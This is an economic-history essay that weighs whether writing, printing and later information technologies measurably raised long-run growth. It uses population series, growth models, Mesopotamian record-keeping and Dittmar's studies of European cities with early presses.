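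The most widely used population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Kremer relied on them for 10,000 BC to 1900. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) also uses them, and fits a model of growth to twelve thousand years of world product. The raw evidence is patchy. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, according to a Coefficient Giving post on Roodman's work, but for other places scholars often estimate population from how many people the local kind of farming could have fed.

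Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because, as Roodman points out, authors copied or adjusted each other's figures. HYDE, a population database that climate modellers use, gives much wider margins of error for early dates: ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for AD 1, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% for 2000. Its compilers interpolate linearly between those dates, which gives about ±83% when scribes in Uruk made their first tablets and ±32% when Gutenberg began printing. They don't say how likely the true figure is to lie within these margins.

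The earliest figures are the weakest. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Writing appeared in the middle of that period, so using Kremer's data to compare growth before and after writing means relying mostly on one author's guess.

Estimates of output add little. The standard source is Angus Maddison, whose series for world product starts in AD 1 and then jumps to 1000 and 1500. DeLong extended an earlier version back a million years by inferring ancient income from ancient population growth. He relied on a pattern from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when income per head was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. Roodman rejects this method because the world was escaping Malthusian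 conditions in that period, and DeLong applied the pattern to times when it was still in them.

Between AD 1 and 1000, income per head fell slightly in Maddison's later estimates but rose according to DeLong's method. Maddison's figures are $467 in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, while DeLong's method gives $404, $494 and $512.

Roodman's own series also relies on assumptions. He sets income at $400 a head for 10,000 BC and earlier, and assumes that between Maddison's dates it rose and fell with population. As a result, income in his series falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death. For most of the farming era, an output series is therefore largely derived from population estimates.

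### How large a change would leave a trace

Suppose that a farming population doubles every 900 years, and an invention raises its growth rate by 25% for a thousand years. Without the invention, the population is multiplied by 2^(1000/900), or 2.16, over that period. With it, the exponent is 25% larger and the population is multiplied by 2.62. The invention therefore makes the population about 21% larger than it would otherwise have been.

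A population of 50 million at the start would reach 131 million by the end instead of 108 million. If a historian's best estimate for the end date is 108 million, the true figure could be anywhere from 27 million to 189 million using HYDE's margin of error for AD 1. Using the margin for 1700, it could be between 81 million and 135 million, which still includes 131 million. The estimate of the starting population also has a margin of error.

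Larger or longer-lasting changes in the growth rate would be easier to see. The table shows how many times larger the population would be after each change than if growth had stayed at its old rate. It covers periods of 280 years (from Gutenberg's press to 1730, when growth first speeds up in one of Hanson's fits), 1,000 years, and 4,650 years (from Uruk to Gutenberg).

| Growth rate after the invention | After 280 years | After 1,000 years | After 4,650 years |
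|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old rate | 1.06 | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| Twice the old rate | 1.24 | 2.2 | 36 |
| Ten times the old rate | 7 | 1,024 | about 100 trillion |

If an ancient population estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, the record would not show a rise in the growth rate unless it made the population about twice as large as it would otherwise have been. Printing could have doubled the growth rate and left the population only 24% larger by 1730. A tenfold rise in the growth rate would be obvious within a few centuries, and the industrial acceleration was larger than that.

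We could detect a modest effect of writing by Gutenberg's time, as the last column suggests, only if we knew how fast the population would have grown without writing. The best guide to that is growth before 3200 BC, but the population estimates for that period are the least reliable. Historians may know roughly how much the world's population grew between Uruk and Gutenberg, but not whether it grew faster than before.

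Better counts would not remove the problem entirely, because population also rose and fell for other reasons. The main errors in Hanson's fits are fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so a thousand-year boost from an invention could easily look like one of them.

### Distinct modes or continuous acceleration

Researchers have read the same long series either as a few growth modes, each with a steady rate, or as one smooth acceleration. Hanson reads it the first way, which supports the sceptic's argument because it implies a steady farming-era growth rate that writing and printing did not change. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the average error of his four-mode curve is 1.8%, against 10% for the best curve that accelerates smoothly.

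The close fit is weaker support than it looks, because Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each mode), while a smoothly accelerating curve needs only two or three. The population figures may also be wrong by half, so the fit reflects how smooth the estimates are more than how the population actually grew.

The other reading is that growth has been speeding up all along. In its simplest form:

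growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is the size of the economy (or population) and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, and if B is 1, it doubles whenever the economy doubles. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets DeLong's series as following roughly the B = 1 pattern, although Hanson identified distinct growth modes in mostly the same data.

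Roodman adds depreciation and random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky discovery affects everything that follows. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46%. When he runs the fitted model forward thousands of times from 10,000 BC, actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Taken literally, the model predicts that world product will become infinite, most likely around 2047. Roodman treats that as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of growth suggest.

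On this reading, growth was accelerating, not steady, when writing and printing appeared. If the economy doubled about five times between Uruk and Gutenberg, as it would at Hanson's farming rate, a B of 0.55 implies that the growth rate rose about sevenfold over that period. Kremer's loop between population and ideas would explain the acceleration. In discussing Garfinkel's review, Roodman noted that economists' "technology" covers institutions and culture as well as tools, and that inventions such as the printing press may have prompted institutional changes. So writing and printing may have helped raise the growth rate without causing a sudden jump.

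The growth equation has no separate term for information technology, so it can't show that it contributed to growth. The curve could look the same whether writing contributed a lot or nothing.

The smooth curve also doesn't fit the modern record well. World product grew faster than Roodman's model predicts in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and more slowly since 1960. When he fits the model only to data up to 1700, it gives about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He tested whether errors in the ancient data matter by raising and then lowering all the figures, changing the oldest by a factor of about 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is a good test for errors that run in one direction, but not for scattered errors, which could hide a change around 3200 BC or make one appear where none happened.

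Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from the last few centuries. When Garfinkel estimated the exponent from population data up to 1700, he got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. With an exponent in that range, the growth rate could have halved or risen nearly sixfold over five doublings of population. Even this range takes the ancient estimates at face value, so Garfinkel gives the result little weight.

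### Garfinkel's review and the replies

Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Besides the standard series, he looked at archaeological studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a guide to population. These studies often show regional surges, which the researchers link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel thought the better-grounded data were at least weakly in tension with the claim, but he also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon studies are nearly useless for this question.

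He doesn't endorse steady modes either. He thinks the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration is that growth before industry was erratic, with a rough upper limit. He leans towards a "phase transition" around the Industrial Revolution, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began. His best argument is that Kremer's mechanism depends on the number of people who might have ideas, yet industry began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, is usually thought to have made negligible technical progress in the same period.

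Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of the complaint about data and showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. By the usual estimates, the world's population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about a hundredfold. He finds that much more plausible, and it would leave little evidence of acceleration within the farming era.

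Christiano still prefers smooth acceleration. He thinks a model with three separate modes needs more assumptions and fits terribly after 1500, where the data are best. If the older data are worthless, he argues, they can't count against the simpler model. Garfinkel replied that the centuries after 1500 can't decide the matter, because a transition between two kinds of economy would also look like acceleration. Those centuries were also unusual because potatoes and maize arrived from the Americas and probably fed much of the increase in population.

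Roodman objected that Garfinkel had often tested whether B is 1, even though any B above 0 means that growth accelerates, and Garfinkel agreed. Roodman also pointed out that almost any curve can be said to fit the data if nobody specifies how large and how independent its errors should be. He thought that growth may well have come in episodes, but knew of no simple theory that would produce them. Hanson's model adds up separate growth modes, and taken literally it implies that industry was already growing in the Stone Age but was too small to notice.

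Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, suggested that each invention gives growth a boost that fades as fewer people are left to adopt it, and that apparently steady growth is many such boosts close together. If he is right, the growth rate depends on how often new boosts arrive. Writing could then have raised the rate slightly by making other inventions more frequent, but we could not tell this from a run of good luck using the data.

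Garfinkel ended up considering the two accounts about equally plausible, and Karnofsky concedes on Cold Takes that perfect data might show some of each. This uncertainty is a problem for the sceptic, because if researchers can't tell whether the growth rate was constant or rising across the farming era, they can't say that a technology introduced then left it unchanged.

### Which technologies the data can judge

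For writing, the data rule out a jump in growth like that of the Industrial Revolution. If the growth rate had risen tenfold after 3200 BC and stayed there, the world's population would have become impossibly large long before Gutenberg. The data can't rule out a modest rise, or even a several-fold one if it was gradual. World totals would also show little of writing's early effect, because few people lived in societies that used it at first. If the growth rate doubled for a tenth of the world's population, the world's growth rate would rise by only a tenth.

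Growth does seem to have risen after printing. Garfinkel is confident that the world grew far more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, though he thinks the shape of the increase is very uncertain. The cause is hard to identify because American crops spread over the same centuries. World estimates for a handful of dates can't separate the effect of printing from that of the crops. Evidence from particular towns and countries is more likely to do so.

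The telegraph's period has much better data, but the world economy was accelerating anyway, as Maddison's figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 clearly show. Three dates in a century are too few to separate the telegraph's effect from that of the railways and steamships that spread alongside it, and more dates would not help much if all three raised growth together.

The data are good enough to detect a modest change only for the computer. Estimates of world product are available for every year since 1950. If growth rose by a quarter, from 4% to 5% a year, the economy would be about 21% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. At the farming era's growth rate, a rise of a quarter would take a thousand years to produce the same gap. A 21% error in measuring world product would be hard to miss today. Growth since 1960 has fallen short of Roodman's predictions.

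The remaining doubt about the computer era is whether output statistics capture improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Following Nordhaus, DeLong multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to account for these improvements, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, partly because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody knows by how much. Unmeasured improvements could hide a speed-up caused by computers only if the statistics missed more growth in the computer age than before it.

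## Writing in early states

The population estimates rule out a sudden jump in growth after the invention of writing, but not a modest rise. The earliest uses of writing are a better guide to how large that rise could have been. The first scribes mostly kept accounts for temples, and few people outside the temples could read them.

### From tokens to tablets

Long before anyone wrote, people in Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq and its neighbours, kept count with clay tokens that each stood for a quantity of some good. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) traces the steps from tokens to writing, using the work of archaeologists such as Denise Schmandt-Besserat and Hans Nissen. Officials began to enclose the tokens for a transaction in a hollow clay ball and roll a carved seal over the outside, so that nobody could change the contents without breaking it. On some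 balls they also pressed the tokens into the surface, so a reader could see the quantity without opening the ball. This made the tokens inside unnecessary, and officials replaced the balls with solid, flat tablets, on which they impressed numbers, often with a sign for the goods.

True writing followed at Uruk in about 3300 BC, though the British Museum dates it a century later. Scribes now had enough signs to list people as well as goods, and to combine many transactions in one document. The earliest texts number between 3,000 and 5,000 and are overwhelmingly administrative. Most of the others are word lists, known as lexical lists, which became more common later.

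Seals, tokens and numerical tablets were used across a much wider area than true writing. Towns in northern Mesopotamia went on using seals and tokens, and for a time Susa, in south-western Iran, had numerical tablets but no true writing. A town could therefore run a storehouse without writing, so writing must have added something that tokens and seals couldn't do.

### What a barley account could do

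An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a temple storehouse takes in 10,000 litres of barley at harvest and feeds three groups of workers from it. The scribe's account for a 30-day month might contain the following:

| Group | Workers | Litres a day for each | Litres for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughmen | 20 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Weavers | 35 | 1 | 1,050 |
| Herders | 12 | 2 | 720 |
| Total | 67 | | 2,970 |

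A ball of tokens could store any one of the monthly quantities. The tablet records them all, along with the groups, the numbers of workers and the total. An official who knows that 10,000 litres came in can work out that 7,030 should remain. If he finds only 6,500, he can tell that 530 litres are missing without relying on the storekeeper's memory or honesty. He can also see that the barley will last a little over two more months at this rate, so the temple must cut rations or collect more grain before then.

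Bookkeeping can reduce losses of stored grain, but it does not make barley grow faster. Suppose that theft and spoilage used to take 10% of stored grain and that bookkeeping halves the loss. The grain that reaches people then rises by 5.6%, and even perfect records could raise it by only about 11%. This gain is a one-time increase in the level of supply, not in its growth rate, and it applies only to grain that is stored.

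Accounts may have mattered more by letting one institution manage more land and people. Robert Englund, a specialist in the Uruk tablets, estimated that the next phase of tablets recorded about ten times as much farming as the earliest phase. Farmers did not necessarily grow ten times as much food, because temples may have taken over land that others had farmed, or scribes may have started to record work they had previously left out.

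### China, Mesoamerica and the Inca

People invented writing several times. Benati and colleagues date its first appearance to between 1400 and 1200 BC in China and between 600 and 500 BC in Mesoamerica. Maya and Aztec rulers used writing to boast of their achievements, rank and family connections, and much early Egyptian writing was ceremonial. Chinese rulers used it for their genealogies, but also to count people, goods and land.

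This contrast may partly reflect what survived. Clay tablets and stone inscriptions survive well, but accounts on cloth or bark rot, so Mesoamerican officials may have kept more accounts than we can now find. Still, in all these places rulers and their officials were among the main users of writing, and there is little sign that anyone first developed it to pass on better ways of farming or making things.

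The Inca governed a large empire in the Andes without a script. Their officials kept accounts on quipus, sets of knotted cords on which the type and position of the knots stood for digits. The Asante in West Africa also built a large state without developing writing. A large state therefore does not need a script, but the Inca example suggests that it may need some way to record numbers. For a barley account, knots would work nearly as well as signs on clay.

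### Taxes, states and writing

The crops people grew may help explain the link between states and record-keeping. In *The origin of the state*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue that hierarchy arose where people came to depend on cereals, because an elite could easily take part of the harvest. Cereals ripen above ground at a predictable time and keep well in storage. Many root crops can stay in the ground until farmers need them, and they rot soon after harvest. A tax collector therefore knows when to come for the barley, can store what he takes, and has a reason to record who has paid.

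Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, tested this sequence on up to 868 cultures. Related cultures often inherit the same customs, so counting each as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence. To avoid this, Opie and Atkinson placed the cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how readily a society gained one trait when it already had another. They had data on writing for fewer than 200 societies:

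| Type of society | With writing | Without writing | Share with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised taxes | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Raised no taxes | 5 | 48 | 9% |
| State | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| Not a state | 16 | 131 | 11% |

In one model, grain comes before taxation and taxation before writing. Writing and statehood each made the other more likely. Societies with writing became states at an estimated rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for those without it, and states adopted writing at an estimated rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for other societies. The model also implies that states never gave up writing once they had it.

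The tax results are the weakest, since they cover only 83 societies. In the model, writing has no tendency to appear in societies without taxes, so the five societies with writing but no taxes presumably count as places that once had taxes and lost them. They may instead have borrowed writing from a neighbour.

The political scientist David Stasavage used the same sample of societies in a 2021 study. According to Benati and colleagues, he found that writing mattered about as much to the origin of states as having land suited to cereals, and that it helped bureaucrats and formal tax collection to appear. An earlier study by Basu, Kirk and Waymire found that larger communities were more likely to keep records. But most of the observations in this sample date from AD 1800 to 1950, so they show which traits went together five thousand years after Uruk. The order in which the first states acquired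 those traits has to be worked out from a model or from archaeology.

Benati and colleagues compiled data on 32 Mesopotamian and Iranian towns at fifty-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BC. After a town adopted true writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings, and more images of rulers and administrators on its seals. The researchers take the seal images as a sign of bureaucracy. Writing made no difference to fortifications or metal weapons.

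When they also controlled for priestly rule, distance from Uruk and a few other conditions, the effect of writing disappeared for every measure except the seals. They suggest that religious rulers adopted writing, which then strengthened the state. But temple rule could equally have produced both the writing and the large buildings. With 32 towns, and writing confined almost entirely to those ruled by priests, the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

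Writing also came after much of the growth that people might credit to it. As the climate dried from about 3700 BC, marshes in southern Mesopotamia turned into farmland and villagers moved into the towns. Uruk was already by far the largest town when its scribes began to write.

### Why growth did not accelerate

Few people could use writing. In Mesopotamia, mainly officials could read at first, and only scribes, who trained for years, could write. Other workers had to feed the trainee scribes.

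But a shortage of readers can't be the whole explanation. After about 2000 BC merchants and other people outside the elite started to use writing, and many private archives survive. If exclusion had been the only obstacle, growth should have sped up enough in the following centuries to be visible even in imprecise estimates of ancient populations.

What people wrote probably mattered more. A record of who owes barley loses almost all its value once the debt is paid, while a written account of a better plough could help farmers for centuries. Nearly all early tablets were of the first kind. Later scribes also recorded medicine, science and ways of predicting the future, and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued that writing allowed clerks to develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy. These helped people measure fields and plan buildings. But most crafts still passed from parent to child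 or from master to apprentice, and the people best placed to improve ploughs were the least likely to read about them.

This is also a better explanation than the two about who received the gains. If population growth had absorbed the gains, farmers would have stayed poor, but by Kremer's argument the extra people should have produced extra ideas and faster growth. House sizes also suggest that population growth did not absorb all the gains. In *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026) measured 1,852 buildings at 80 sites dating from about 13,100 to 580 BC. They treat the size of a house as a sign of how much its household could produce, and by this measure the baseline more than doubled over the period. That growth averaged only about 0.006% a year, and they don't attribute it to writing.

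The state may have taken the gains instead. Chelazzi and Lawrence found that larger settlements had more unequal houses only in politically complex societies, mainly in the major centres. Inequality was not unusually high in settlements that were unusually productive for their size. They conclude that institutions determined who benefited. This is consistent with officials using accounts to collect more grain for themselves.

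A tax on barley, however, only transfers grain from one group to another. It could explain slow growth only if it discouraged farmers from improving their land, or paid for things like monuments that added nothing to later harvests. The larger government buildings in towns with writing are consistent with this, but the same officials also organised irrigation. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, argues that early governments varied widely and at times "fostered order and prosperity". The University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022) quotes Mayshar's stronger claim that productive root crops "prevented the emergence of states and impeded economic development". If he is right, some of the taxed grain supported economic development.

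Countries that developed states and writing early did not gain a lasting lead. Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2014), in *State History and Economic Development*, found that the countries where the oldest states arose, including Iraq, Egypt and China, are poorer today than younger countries that inherited their civilisations. This is weak evidence about writing itself because so much else has happened since, but it is what we would expect if the benefits of writing spread to neighbours and left no permanent difference in growth.

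### Growth through larger states

The best case for a larger effect is that writing allowed states to grow beyond the size that officials could manage from memory. A larger state can keep the peace over a wider area, so people trade more and encounter more of each other's ideas. Writing would then have contributed to growth even if nobody had used it to record useful techniques.

The main evidence comes from *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020), which uses Seshat, a databank of historical societies, to follow 285 states and smaller societies in 30 regions from the Neolithic to shortly before industrialization. Earlier researchers had summarized each society with nine scores, for population, territory, capital city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

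The nine scores mostly rise together, and a single measure combining them captures 77% of the variation. A second measure, which captures only 6%, is high when a society's writing, texts and money are advanced for its size, and low when its population and territory are large for its level of record-keeping. Shin and colleagues found that the average of the second measure falls, then rises, then falls again as overall complexity increases.

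They interpret the pattern as three stages. Societies first grow mainly in size. At a point they call the Scale Threshold, growth in size slows relative to improvements in writing, texts and money. Past the Information Threshold, growth in size again outpaces those improvements. On this view, a society without good records eventually stops growing, and better records allow it to expand again. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold in about 3600 BC, before it had writing, and near the Information Threshold in about 2100 BC.

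The most detailed example is Japan's Kansai region, which was just below the Information Threshold in about AD 400 and above it a century later. By AD 600 its rulers had adopted Chinese script, taxes on a Chinese model and a formal law code, and the dominant clan had expanded its territory. But the expansion had begun in the fifth century, so by these dates it came before the script. The script may have helped rulers keep territory they had won without it.

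Shin and colleagues inferred the three stages from a shape they identified by eye, in a database they describe as still quite small. It leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, so it provides little evidence about writing in the Americas. The last convergence may have occurred partly because societies had reached the top of the available scores. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted the societies in Seshat with a different method and also found that a script may have played a role in the shift from simpler to more complex societies, but they couldn't tell whether it was a cause.

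The Inca fit the theory poorly. In about AD 1500 the region around their capital, Cuzco, was the only one in the American sample past the Information Threshold, yet its score on the smaller measure was very low, at −2.26. The Inca had therefore grown large with little information processing, as the database defines it. One possible explanation is that the quipu served many of the purposes of writing and the scores understate its importance. Shin and colleagues also suggest that most American societies stayed small because they had no animals to carry people or heavy loads, and so were under less pressure to develop writing. On this account, growth in size led to writing, at least in the early stages.

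Even if writing did enlarge states, the effect on output need not have been large. Conquest enlarges a state without adding to the world's population or output. Any gain has to come from what people do differently inside the larger state, and the change archaeologists can measure best is living in bigger towns. Chelazzi and Lawrence tested a theory that people in larger settlements produce more because they meet more often. It predicts that doubling a settlement's population raises output per household by about 12%. They found no such pattern in the Neolithic and only ambiguous signs of it in the following period. The full pattern appeared in the Bronze Age, soon after the invention of writing.

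Suppose that writing alone allowed a tenth of the population to move from villages of 300 people to towns of 10,000. By the 12% rule, each household that moved would produce about 79% more, raising total output by about 8%. Spread over a thousand years, this would add a little under 0.008 percentage points a year to a farming-era growth rate of about 0.077%, making growth about a tenth faster. Growth would then return to its old rate unless the larger population or the new contacts kept producing more ideas. The assumption also overstates writing's role, since towns had other causes, including irrigation and trade.

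Writing could also have helped by preventing losses. Shin and colleagues ask whether some societies collapsed because their records were too poor for their size, but leave the question to future research. In Mesopotamia after about 3200 BC, the towns of the north, which had never adopted true writing, shrank into villages, while the literate cities of the south kept growing. This fits the idea, but rainfall may be enough to explain the difference, because the climate was getting drier and the north depended on rain, while the south could extend its irrigation.

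## Printing, book prices and city growth before 1600

The evidence on printing's first 150 years is much better than that on early writing. Population figures survive for hundreds of European cities, some with early presses and some without, so economists can compare these cities instead of relying on a few estimates of world population.

### Cheaper books, and more of them

Printing made copying much cheaper. In 1483 the Ripoli press paid 3 florins per 20 pages to typeset Plato's dialogues and printed almost 1,000 copies, according to *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by Dittmar and Seabold (2017). A good scribe charged 1 florin to copy 20 pages, so typesetting cost about one three-hundredth as much per copy.

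The price of a book fell much less than that, because printers still had to buy paper and work the press. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that it fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500. In the Netherlands, the price then took three centuries to halve. In England, it levelled off at about a third of its level before Gutenberg. The English series has only 32 price quotes from before 1450, for manuscripts of varying size and quality, so its starting price is only a rough estimate.

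Book production also began to grow faster. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, output in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before printing (about 0.7% growth a year) and every 43 years afterwards (about 1.6%). Over three centuries, the old rate would multiply output by about 7 and the new rate by about 126.

The figures come from Buringh and van Zanden (2009), *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, and the early ones are weak. Buringh and van Zanden estimated manuscript production from a sample of surviving manuscripts, then made many corrections for places and periods that the sample covers badly. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogues by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500 and 1,000 in 1800. This method misses books that left no trace, so AI Impacts treats the printed figures as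 a lower bound. The assumed print run only doubles between 1500 and 1800, so it explains little of the growth in that period. The medieval doubling time of 104 years is much less certain.

Better presses can't explain the continued growth in book production, since printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. Buringh and van Zanden attribute the growth to lower prices and higher literacy. After 1500, prices fell slowly or not at all, so most of the growth must have come from people buying more books at much the same price. Printing was therefore followed by a lasting rise in the growth rate of book production, with no comparable rise in the economy as a whole.

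### Clark's argument that the effect was too small to measure

The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in a 2001 working paper that printing's effect on the whole economy was "unmeasurably small". According to Dittmar, Clark's reasons were that books were a very small sector and that people bought only modestly more of them when prices fell.

A sector's contribution to national productivity growth is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of national output, a calculation that Clark (2006) applies to the Industrial Revolution in *A Farewell to Alms*. In a competitive industry, productivity is the cost of the inputs divided by the price of the product. If wages and other input costs had stayed the same, a fall of two thirds in book prices over fifty years would mean that productivity in book production had tripled, or grown by 2.2% a year.

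That is nearly as fast as cotton in the Industrial Revolution, which Clark puts at 2.4% a year. But textiles made up 11% of English national income and produced more than half of English productivity growth between the 1760s and the 1860s. If books made up 0.1% of output in 1450, the same kind of progress would have added about 0.002 percentage points a year to growth, or 0.11% in total over the fifty years.

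It also matters how many more books people buy when the price falls by 1%, because this determines whether the sector's share of spending shrinks or grows, as in Baumol's argument. The table shows the total gain in national output when book prices fall by two thirds.

| Share of spending on books at the start | Weak response (0.5% more books) | Proportional response (1% more) | Strong response (2% more) |
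|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Even the largest of these gains would be hard to find in the records. By Clark's estimates, English productivity in about 1450 was 88% of its level in the 1860s. It then dropped, and did not begin to rise steadily until about 1600. Other economists find a smaller drop, but a gain of 1% or 2% would not show up in either set of estimates.

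Dittmar's main objection is that this calculation, like any based on spending shares, leaves out what other people gained when readers used their knowledge. Joerg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that countries that produced more books had higher wages, but they had to simulate the wages, and book production may reflect literacy as much as useful knowledge. Most economists have found no effect of printing on national productivity or income, much as they found none for computers until the mid-1990s.

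### Cities with and without presses

Dittmar, an economist now at the London School of Economics, looked for wider gains from printing in cities. He found that 205 of Europe's 1,811 historic cities had a press by 1500. Hardly any figures for city incomes survive, so he used population growth instead. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for better wages and opportunities.

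Printers preferred large cities, and large cities usually grew slowly, so a simple comparison could mislead. Dittmar therefore compared cities of similar size in the same country and allowed for other advantages, such as having a port, a navigable river or a university, or being a capital. He concluded that cities with early presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. His separate estimates vary widely. The table below gives rough 95% ranges calculated from his standard errors.

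| Cities compared | How much larger press cities were by 1600 because of faster growth | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 495 cities | 21% | 8% to 36% |
| 202 cities with a population figure for every century | 40% | 5% to 89% |
| Seaports among the 202 | 4 times as large | 1.8 to 9 times |
| Inland cities among the 202 | 11% | 18% smaller to 48% larger |
| 410 cities, using distance from Mainz | 78% | 1% to 215% |

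Cities that later got a press had not grown noticeably faster between 1400 and 1500. Their lead over other cities was 21% by 1600, 30% by 1700 and 35% by 1800, although the set of cities changes slightly between these estimates. Most of the lead had therefore opened by 1600, which looks much more like a one-time gain in size than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

The gain was concentrated in ports. Sixteen of the 45 seaports had an early press, and the four-fold advantage depends on those 16. The gain in the 67 inland cities with presses was too small to distinguish from zero. Ports were somewhat less likely than other cities to get a press, so printers probably did not simply pick the most promising ports. Dittmar thinks the press helped ports more because merchants with cheap water transport could make more use of better commercial methods.

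The effect also varied by country. Germany and Italy had 61 of the 135 press cities in his simplest comparison, yet their press cities grew only 2% to 4% more over the century than their other cities. In the Netherlands, press cities grew more slowly than other cities. The large differences came from countries such as Spain, where press cities grew while the others shrank on average. War may explain part of this, because presses helped to spread the Reformation, and the religious conflicts that followed did great damage in the Netherlands and later in Germany.

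### Distance from Mainz

Even a careful comparison can't control for everything a printer knew about a city's prospects. Dittmar therefore needed an instrument, a variable that affected whether a city got a press but had no other effect on its growth. He chose distance from Mainz.

Casting metal type required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades few people outside Gutenberg's circle knew it. The printers who set up presses across Europe were almost all Germans, and most had been apprentices in Mainz or had learned from former apprentices. They travelled until they found a financial backer and enough customers, then tended to stay. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get an early press. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had none.

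The calculation has three steps:

1. Each time the distance from Mainz doubled, a city's chance of having a press by 1500 fell by about 4 percentage points.
2. Each doubling of the distance also reduced the city's growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 2%.
3. If distance reduced growth only by making a press less likely, then a 4-point difference in the chance of a press is worth 2% of growth, and a certain press is worth about 25 times as much.

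The unrounded estimate is that a press made a city 78% larger. Dittmar repeated the estimate using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. Wittenberg was a useful check because Martin Luther's ideas spread from there and Protestants wanted people to read the Bible.

The third step is the weak one, since cities near Mainz may have had other advantages. Dittmar found no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth from 1400 to 1500, before printing could have mattered. But the estimate for that century has the same sign as the later one and is larger. It is insignificant only because it is imprecise, and the test can't rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster. The very wide range in the table is a further reason to prefer the smaller estimates.

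*How the medium shapes the message* (2015) uses the same instrument to study famous people. It finds that each year's delay in getting a press postponed a city's first notable scientist or artist by about 13 years, with no clear effect on political leaders. The 13-year effect is hard to believe, and its size suggests that being near Mainz benefited cities in ways other than bringing them a press.

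### Merchants' manuals and competing printers

Dittmar thinks the press helped cities mainly through business education. The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, was for young people who wanted to become merchants. Such books taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits. For example, readers learned that if one partner put 200 ducats into a voyage and another put in 300, they should split a profit of 100 ducats into 40 and 60.

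Printers produced hundreds of different manuals for merchants between 1480 and 1550. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a merchant records every transaction twice, as a debit and as a credit, so that the two totals must agree. Other manuals contained tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs.

Italian merchants had developed many of these methods by the 1300s, but the methods spread slowly until printers published them. The press made existing knowledge easier to access, a gain that should fade once most merchants have learned it. The output of new manuals grew quickly at first, but by the late 1500s growth had settled at about 1% a year.

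Much of the benefit stayed near the press because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added 20% to their price, so printers often reprinted a book locally instead of shipping it. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together. Industrial techniques spread less through books than through skilled workers who moved from place to place. Even the method for casting type has no known printed description before 1540.

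Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that cities grew more where printers published more business education books. In the 2017 draft, which covers more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600, they found no robust link between other kinds of printing and city growth. About 35% of all publications were religious. Production estimates count every book, so they are a poor measure of how much economically useful knowledge was spreading.

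Competition affected what readers could buy. Nearly 40% of the cities with printers had only one firm, and almost 20% had two. Where a city had several firms, they often agreed not to compete. To study the effects of more competition, Dittmar and Seabold looked at cities where a printer had died, since a death could break up such an agreement and let new firms in. In related research, *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar found that a firm printed less after its owner died, but the city as a whole printed more.

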